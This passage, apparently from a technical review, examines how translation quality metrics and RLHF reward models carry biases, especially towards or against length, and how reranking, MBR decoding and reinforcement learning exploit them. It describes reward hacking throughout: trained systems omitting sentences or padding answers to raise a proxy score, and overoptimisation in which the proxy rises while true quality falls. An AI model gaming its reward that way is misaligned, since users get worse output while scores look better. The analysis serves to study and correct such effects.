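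Guidance also gives the scorer's mistakes more chances to affect the text than reranking does, because the scorer influences hundreds of choices per document instead of one, and each choice limits what can follow. Human ratings of the guided translations would show whether these mistakes build up.

### What people think of the winners

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) reports human ratings of translations selected by metrics. Kovacs et al. generated 128 candidates per source with Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected one by either QE reranking or minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. MBR decoding scores each candidate with a reference-based metric, using all the other candidates in place of a human reference, and keeps the one with the best average score. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

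The table compares greedy translations with those that MetricX-23 QE selected, averaged over 14 language pairs.

| Evaluator | Greedy | Selected by MetricX-23 QE | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23 QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 | Selected |
| MetricX-23 (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 | Selected |
| xCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 | Selected |
| COMETKiwi (2022) | 77.5 | 77.6 | Selected |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.4 | Greedy |
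| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 | Greedy |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 | Greedy |

Selecting translations with MetricX-23 QE removed 70 per cent of the penalty, as measured by MetricX-23 QE itself. But in professional-style MQM ratings of 400 sources in each of six language pairs, selecting with a single metric did not beat greedy decoding overall, and the translations chosen by MetricX-23 QE were rated slightly worse. In four combinations of metric and language pair, including MetricX-23 QE on English–Malayalam, the selected translations were significantly worse. Related metrics had nonetheless scored them as significantly better, so evaluating with a different learned metric would not have exposed the problem.

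Selecting translations by metric score can favor a fluent mistranslation. In one example, a Chinese seller says that an order hasn't gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX or xCOMET-XXL selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet. It reads well, but the rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that selection used to help mainly by improving fluency and style. Modern language models are already fluent, so selection has less room to make improvements that offset a loss of accuracy. This would also explain why earlier studies found that people preferred metric-selected translations.

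Combining metrics worked better. The most successful method ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters scored its translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding. The researchers think the metrics' biases partly cancel, since a bad translation has to score well on many of them at once to be chosen.

Averaging several metrics would not remove a length bias that they all share. Suppose four metrics share a length effect of 1, and each also has independent noise of 1.5. Averaging them halves the noise to 0.75 and raises the gain in quality from 1.00 to 1.29. Without the shared length effect, the gain after averaging would be 1.66. Gemini 2.5 Flash was biased towards longer translations and the learned metrics towards shorter ones, so adding such a judge to an ensemble might reduce the bias more than adding another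 learned metric, but none of these studies tested this.

Kovacs and colleagues did not vary length, and they warn that document-level translation could give different results. Their English–German sources are paragraphs, while those for most other pairs are single sentences, but comparing the pairs doesn't isolate the effect of length. Among the rated translations, the rank correlation between MetricX-23 QE and human scores was 0.05 for English–German and 0.29 for Chinese–English. It was also only 0.07 for English–Hindi, whose sources are single sentences, so short text doesn't guarantee good agreement. The ratings are public, and grouping the English–German ones by length would be an easy first test.

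#### Choosing a different evaluator

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference, which occurs when a metric influences a system's output and then evaluates that output. They found it weaker when developers use the metric only to filter training data. They trained small translation models on 80,000 examples chosen, either at random or by a QE metric, from a pool of 10 million. COMETKiwi's selection improved English–Chinese translation according to all nine metrics, although each learned metric still tended to give higher scores to a model trained on data that it or a closely related metric had chosen.

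MBR decoding caused more disagreement between the metrics. On English–Chinese, selecting with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered chrF from 43.23 to 39.75. The two scores still moved in the same direction for about 63 per cent of individual translations. The conflict came from about a third of the translations, for which COMET-22 rose and chrF fell.

The same pattern appeared in WMT's 2024 competition. A system called Tower-v2 used COMET-based MBR decoding, and automatic metrics, but not human raters, ranked it first in all 11 language pairs that Pombal and colleagues examined. To find out which metric agreed best with human raters on such a system, the researchers compared human and metric rankings for all pairs of systems that included Tower-v2.

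| Evaluator | Agreement (SPA), all pairs | Agreement (SPA), strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, used for selection | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Evaluating with another learned metric was no better than using the one that had chosen the translations, and chrF was much worse, perhaps because it penalises good translations whose wording differs from the reference. MintAdjust, the researchers' own correction, learns from translations that no metric has selected to predict COMET-22 scores from other metrics' scores. It then replaces the inflated score with the predicted one. Its improvement over COMET-22 was tiny across all pairs and small among strong systems. A length bias common to all the metrics would probably survive this correction, because the scores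 used for the prediction would contain it too.

The organisers of WMT's 2025 competition faced the same problem on longer texts. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) scored segments of about 100 words with learned metrics and LLM judges. They warn that the ranking may favour systems that use reranking. They included LLM judges partly to counter this bias, but some teams had used the same kind of judge as a reward. They also warn that researchers usually establish metrics' reliability on sentences.

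The two kinds of evaluator sometimes differed widely. For English–Czech, xCOMET-XL gave the entry Laniqo the second-highest score, 0.608, and gave Claude 4 0.522. GPT-4.1, as a judge, gave Laniqo 69.9 and Claude 4 83.0. The ranking doesn't include how each system was trained, so the gap doesn't prove that Laniqo was tuned to the metrics, but Lavie and colleagues' later comparison with human ratings suggests that tuning mattered in 2025.

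### Training on the score

Reranking can only choose from translations a system already produces, but training can make a rare kind of translation common. If one translation in 100 omitted a sentence and the metric always scored such translations highest, reranking 32 candidates would select one about 28 per cent of the time. Training that doubled the odds of such a translation each round would raise its share from 1 to 91 per cent in ten rounds.

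A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several outputs for the same source and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. A penalty for a long source cancels here too, but a penalty for a long translation remains. If a metric deducts 0.1 points per token of translation, omitting a 20-token sentence raises the reward by 2 points. Unless the metric penalises the omission by more than that, training will encourage the system to leave sentences out.

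*PEGRL* (2026) trains a model to translate a text and then correct its own translation. The reward for the correction combines COMETKiwi with chrF++ or BLEU, which compare the output with a human translation, and the initial translation earns the average reward of its corrections. The method also penalizes excessively long outputs. chrF++ and BLEU should discourage omissions, which the length penalty can't prevent, since missing content leaves parts of the reference unmatched. The combined reward therefore guards against a weakness of QE, but only where references exist.

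*Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several rewards, none of them a QE metric, in GRPO training for translating documents with markup, and shows that the results depend heavily on the reward. Using a metric as the reward was the most reliable way to raise it. Rewarding similarity to the reference's structure also improved the translated text, but rewarding valid XML alone made both the text and the structure worse. XML validity doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the system could earn that reward without translating well.

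#### One metric for training and evaluation

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LOONG*, trained and evaluated a translation system with the same metric, COMET-22. The system, Loong, translates long documents a few sentences at a time. It keeps summaries, earlier sentence pairs and a record of names, and learns which of these to use for the next passage. To create training data, the researchers sampled seven ways of choosing the context and five translations for each, then used COMET-22 to score the translations against a human reference. They paired the best and worst translations for direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one.

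Two of the three evaluation measures also use COMET-22, one on separate sentences and the other with preceding sentences as context. The third is a GPT-4.1 rating of general quality, coherence and consistency. The study's average of the three therefore gives two thirds of the weight to the model used to select the training data.

However, the two evaluators mostly agree. Across four language models, two test sets and two directions, COMET-22's sentence scores put Loong ahead of every competing method in all 16 comparisons, and GPT-4.1's ratings did so in 14. In the other two, the older translation agent DelTA led by 0.2 points on GPT-4.1's ratings. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, tuning raised the sentence-level COMET-22 score from 84.6 to 86.4 and the GPT-4.1 rating from 62.5 to 73.0. Since GPT-4.1 was not used to choose the training data, these results are reasonable evidence that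 Loong learned more than how to score well on COMET-22. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that COMET may be an imperfect proxy for what people want from a translated document.

Loong also avoids much of the length problem, because it keeps every translated sentence aligned with its source and COMET-22 scores each sentence separately. But rewarding sentences separately does little to encourage consistency across a document. Leaving the summaries of earlier passages out of the training data lowered the sentence-level COMET-22 score by only 0.2 points, but lowered the GPT-4.1 rating by 3.3. The scales differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the summaries seem to have improved something that COMET-22 hardly measures. A developer who tuned Loong by COMET-22 alone might have removed the summaries to save time.

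## What reward models for general text add

Reward models for general text usually learn from preferences. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and the model learns to give the chosen answer the higher number. In the usual form, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B for prompt x is

P(A beats B) = exp(R(x, A)) / (exp(R(x, A)) + exp(R(x, B)))

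where R is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent.

Adding five points to the rewards of both answers in a pair doesn't change the predicted probability that one is preferred, so training on pairs doesn't directly teach a reward model how to score answers to a long prompt relative to answers to a short one. A QE metric learns from absolute scores, so it can learn to mark down every translation of a long source. A reward model learns about length mostly from differences between answers to the same prompt, where a length bias can change which one scores higher.

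### Why the bias runs the other way

The learned translation metrics slightly favoured the shorter of two candidates, but reward models usually favour the longer answer. A source text largely fixes what its translation should contain, so an extra sentence is either an error or another place to make one, and MQM has no credit for added content. But a good answer to "Why is the sky blue?" can be 30 or 300 words long, and the extra words may include an example that the rater finds useful.

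Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7, 59.6 and 63.1 per cent of the pairs in three sets of preference data.

Shrinkage can make a translation metric mark down long texts, because their average penalties are larger. In preference data, longer answers win more often, so the same process marks them up. If longer answers win 63.1 per cent of the time and a reward model can't distinguish two answers by quality, its best prediction is a 63.1 per cent chance that the longer one wins. This corresponds to a reward advantage of ln(0.631 / 0.369), or about 0.54 points. The difference in ratings alone can therefore give the two models opposite length biases, even if they learn in the same way.

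Longer answers may deserve part of this advantage, since raters may prefer them for explaining more. It becomes a bias when the reward model also scores answers higher for padding.

### How much of the improvement came from length

Singhal and colleagues wanted to know how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They started with versions of Llama-7B already trained to follow instructions, trained a reward model on each of three datasets, and then trained the language model to score higher on that reward model. WebGPT contains human preferences between answers to open-ended questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers as preferences. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model followed instructions to write both the better and the worse replies.

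| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of length and reward, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
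| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To find the share of the gain that was not due to length, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If 100-token answers earn the same reward as before, but the model now writes 230-token answers, the whole gain comes from length. On WebGPT, the old and new answers overlapped little in length, so the 2 per cent share not due to length is a rough estimate. A second run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the lengths closer together, and that share was still only 15.1 per cent. Stack's starting answers were already close to the length limit, so lengthening them could add less reward.

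For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

A crude reward scores answers only by how close they are to a target length. For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of that length earns 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens earn 0.5. This reward won about as often as the learned reward on all three datasets. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

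However, length alone doesn't explain the win rates. The length-only model for WebGPT averaged 118 tokens and beat the starting model 56 per cent of the time. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent, so training on length must have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. Without that penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate dropped to 53 per cent.

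In this study, these learned rewards added little to what a length target could achieve, at least as judged by prompted language models standing in for people. The researchers warn that these evaluators may favour long answers too. The models studied are also small by current standards, and the answers are short.

### Correcting for length

Singhal and colleagues tried both to discourage length during reinforcement learning and to remove the reward model's bias towards it. Rescaling the reward during training on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers won 49 per cent of comparisons with the longer ones, so the extra 100 tokens had apparently added almost nothing. But the results varied between datasets, and a direct penalty on length stopped the reward from improving at all on WebGPT and Stack.

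They also balanced the preference data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the language model then wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before reinforcement learning, and beat the model trained with the ordinary reward 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but lowered the reward model's accuracy to 52.6 per cent, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

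Balancing the training data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often may not remove length bias if the easiest examples to learn still favour longer answers. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward models' predictions remained uncertain for most of them. The confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, including most of the wrong ones.

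#### A bias that isn't a straight line

Subtracting a fixed amount per token assumes that the hundredth token raises the reward as much as the thousandth. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, dropped this assumption and trained a small network to predict the reward from an answer's length alone. They then retrained the reward model to match the raters' judgments while keeping its scores as uncorrelated as possible with the small network's predictions. They alternated between training the two models, switching every eight steps.

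The researchers tested the result on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. The table separates pairs in which raters preferred the longer answer (58 per cent of the data) from those in which they preferred the shorter one.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
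| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed penalty per token | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fitted correction | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, fixed penalty per token | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, fitted correction | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The standard Gemma model chose correctly less than half the time when raters preferred the shorter answer. The fitted correction reduced the accuracy gap between these pairs and those where raters preferred the longer answer from 33 points to less than 3. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the model became less accurate when raters preferred the longer answer. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed both the bias and the effect of the correction.

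The correction also improved selection. When the reward model chose the best of eight answers, the correction reduced the average length of the chosen answers from 148 tokens to 125 with Qwen and from 179 to 123 with Gemma. GPT-4 compared these answers with the starting model's, and the win rate was adjusted statistically to remove the estimated effect of length. The adjusted win rate rose from 68.3 to 72.6 per cent with Qwen and from 62.9 to 66.7 per cent with Gemma.

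Zhao and colleagues report that the reward rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes falls slightly. These are average rewards, which combine quality and bias, so the flattening does not show that the bias stops at 100 tokens. If answers beyond that length tended to ramble, their lower quality could offset a bias that was still growing. Because the rewards also reflect quality, removing all correlation with length may take away credit that some long answers deserve. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people often like detail and sometimes ask for it.

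### One reward model and several answer lengths

Training with a reward model does not always produce longer answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on sets of 5,000 prompts. They kept the training method the same and varied the prompts and the reward, which came from either a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, or a verifier that only checks whether the final answer is correct. The table gives the trained models' median answer length on AlpacaEval, a test set of open-ended instructions, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

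| Training prompts | Reward | Median tokens | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 668 | 4.3% |
| Mathematics or general questions | Verifier | 434–440 | 29.9–35.1% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 400 | 34.3% |
| General questions with known answers | Reward model | 528 | 47.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 665 | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 729 | 61.2% |

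Training with the same reward model led to answers of 400 or 729 tokens, depending on the training prompts. The median length exceeded the base model's only when training used chat prompts alone. A plausible reason is that extra text is seldom useful in answering a mathematics problem, so it adds little reward, while elaboration often increases the reward on chat prompts.

The base model is an awkward baseline for length, however, because its answers often run on. On Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts, about a quarter of its answers hit the limit of 4,096 tokens. Training on chat prompts raised the median there from 613 tokens to 970, but the mean fell from 1,444 to 1,062 because fewer answers ran on. Even the model trained on mathematics had a higher median on Arena-Hard than the base model, at 698 tokens, although its AlpacaEval answers were much shorter than the base model's.

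Length doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the chat-trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 79.4 to 77.0 per cent. The model trained on mathematics with a verifier fell from 64.2 to 62.8, so the gap between them shrank by only one point. The adjustment had a larger effect on AlpacaEval, where it lowered the score of the model trained on half mathematics and half chat by 14 points. All these comparisons use LLM judges. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but still put the chat-trained model well ahead.

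This result is much better for reward models than the one from 2023, but the difference isn't a direct measure of progress because the two studies used different setups. Yin and colleagues used a newer reward model, started from a base model instead of one that already followed instructions, and applied no penalty for drifting from that starting model. They also didn't train a model with a reward based only on length, which would have shown how much of the gain length alone can reproduce.

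### When more optimisation makes the answers worse

Length bias is one reason a reward can keep rising after quality has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this general problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid collecting a large number of human ratings, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

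Their formulas use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the original model. With n candidates, best-of-n selection has

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, the gold reward followed

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

for best-of-n selection, and

gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Broadly, α describes how quickly the true reward rises at the start, and β how strongly further optimisation works against it. For best-of-n selection, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

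| Candidates | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, going from 32 candidates to 147 improves quality very little, and 60,000 candidates are hardly better than four. The proxy's score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it also fit later results for up to 60,000.

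Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more preference data also gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the gold reward that the model could reach at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

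Gao and colleagues argue that ordinary random noise can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls, because such noise only slows the gains from selection. They think optimisation moves the answers outside the range in which the proxy learned to judge them. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

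They did not vary length in the experiment, though, so the curves don't show that length caused the decline. They mention that optimised models in other experiments wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. If the gold model and the proxy both favour long answers, the experiment counts the extra length as an improvement, which hides the bias. The curves show only where the proxy's and the gold model's scores diverge, and people might have stopped seeing improvement earlier.

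*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) keeps this design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula also accounts for the amount of preference data and explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. But the gold standard is still a model, so the experiments would not reveal a bias that it shares with the proxies.

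Correcting for length doesn't prevent overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, still declined with too much optimisation. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. A length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse, so length bias is only one of the flaws that optimisation can exploit.

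### Whether reward models fail on unfamiliar lengths

A scorer can prefer long answers and still rank them accurately against each other. Suppose it judges quality perfectly but adds one point per 100 tokens. It favours length everywhere, yet it ranks two 3,000-token answers as accurately as two 30-token answers. Another scorer might have no preference for length but guess at random once answers exceed 2,000 tokens. The studies by Singhal et al. and Zhao et al. are good evidence that reward models prefer length. They don't show that reward models become unreliable beyond the lengths they learned from, and other work offers much less evidence of that.

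#### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested how one reward model, trained to compare English summaries, performed on text unlike its training data. The researchers machine-translated the original text, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

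| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and unfamiliar prompts lowered it by only 2. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also grew when the answers were in another language. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the translation system, which could have obscured a small difference between two summaries or added errors.

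LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words, with the same general result. Neither method was designed to vary length. The study shows that a reward model can perform worse on unfamiliar answers than on unfamiliar prompts, but answers can differ from the training data in many ways, and a 2,000-token answer in plain English may differ less than a short one in German.

Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. Apparently, the model could often pick the better summary without using the source text. That would be a serious weakness with a long prompt, where one sentence many pages earlier may make a fluent answer wrong.

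The researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the rewards, treating a pair as more familiar when its rewards were high. This worked moderately well for translated answers, but it is a poor safeguard against length bias, because a long answer that the model overrates would have a high reward and so look familiar.

#### Long contexts

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on long contexts by giving them a question, a document and two answers, and asking which answer was better. Most of these models are generative, meaning they write a verdict and an explanation, much as an LLM judge does. The table shows the models' accuracy, to the nearest per cent, by context length in tokens. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

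| Scorer | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 49% | 58% | 57% | 65% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 57% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 46% | 37% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 60% | 58% | 61% | 52% | 59% | 43% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65% | 55% | 27% | 17% | 19% | 1% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, retrained | 65% | 55% | 55% | 48% | 53% | 74% |

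Some scorers' accuracy collapsed as the context grew. Con-J's fell to 0.8 per cent at 128,000 tokens, which poor judgement alone can't explain, since random guessing would score far higher. Tang and colleagues found that the models often failed to answer in the required format or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. Truncation doesn't explain the fall, because Con-J's accuracy had already dropped to 27.4 per cent at 16,000 tokens, half of its 32,000-token window.

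Gemini and Qwen2.5-72B were most accurate on the longest contexts, which suggests those pairs may have been easier. The comparison between lengths is therefore uncertain even for models that followed the format. The verdicts treated as correct are also uncertain, because Tang and colleagues derived them from automatic metrics. For summaries, they used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference. A reward model that preferred a better summary worded differently from the reference would be marked wrong.

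To train models for long contexts, the researchers cut each document down to the relevant passages and had a strong model judge the answers. They then restored the rest of the document and kept the verdict as the label. After a further stage that rewarded consistent explanations, Con-J's average accuracy over the six lengths rose from 30.7 to 58.4 per cent, while its accuracy on short texts stayed about the same. Some of this gain must come from learning the format. Standard methods of extending the context window also helped with long texts but made the model worse on short ones.

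Reward models that output a single number may not show the largest drops, because they can't get the format wrong. Singhal et al., Zhao et al. and Yin et al. all used such models. Tang et al. tested two and found that they were already accurate on long contexts and that the new training improved them by only about two points.

#### Long answers

Tests with long contexts may still have short answers, so a long context is more like a long source document than a long answer. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests long answers directly. Current reward models did significantly worse on them than their high overall performance would suggest. But the effects of answer length and of an error's position in the answer differed between models. If every reward model failed once answers exceeded a certain length, their results should have followed a more similar pattern.

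The lower accuracy also doesn't show that length is the cause, because long-form tasks may be harder to judge for other reasons, such as having more points on which two answers can differ. Few language models could reliably write more than 1,000 tokens on request, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5, which could produce more than 2,000. If the longest answers come mostly from Gemini 2.5, reward models might judge them less accurately because of its style as well as their length.
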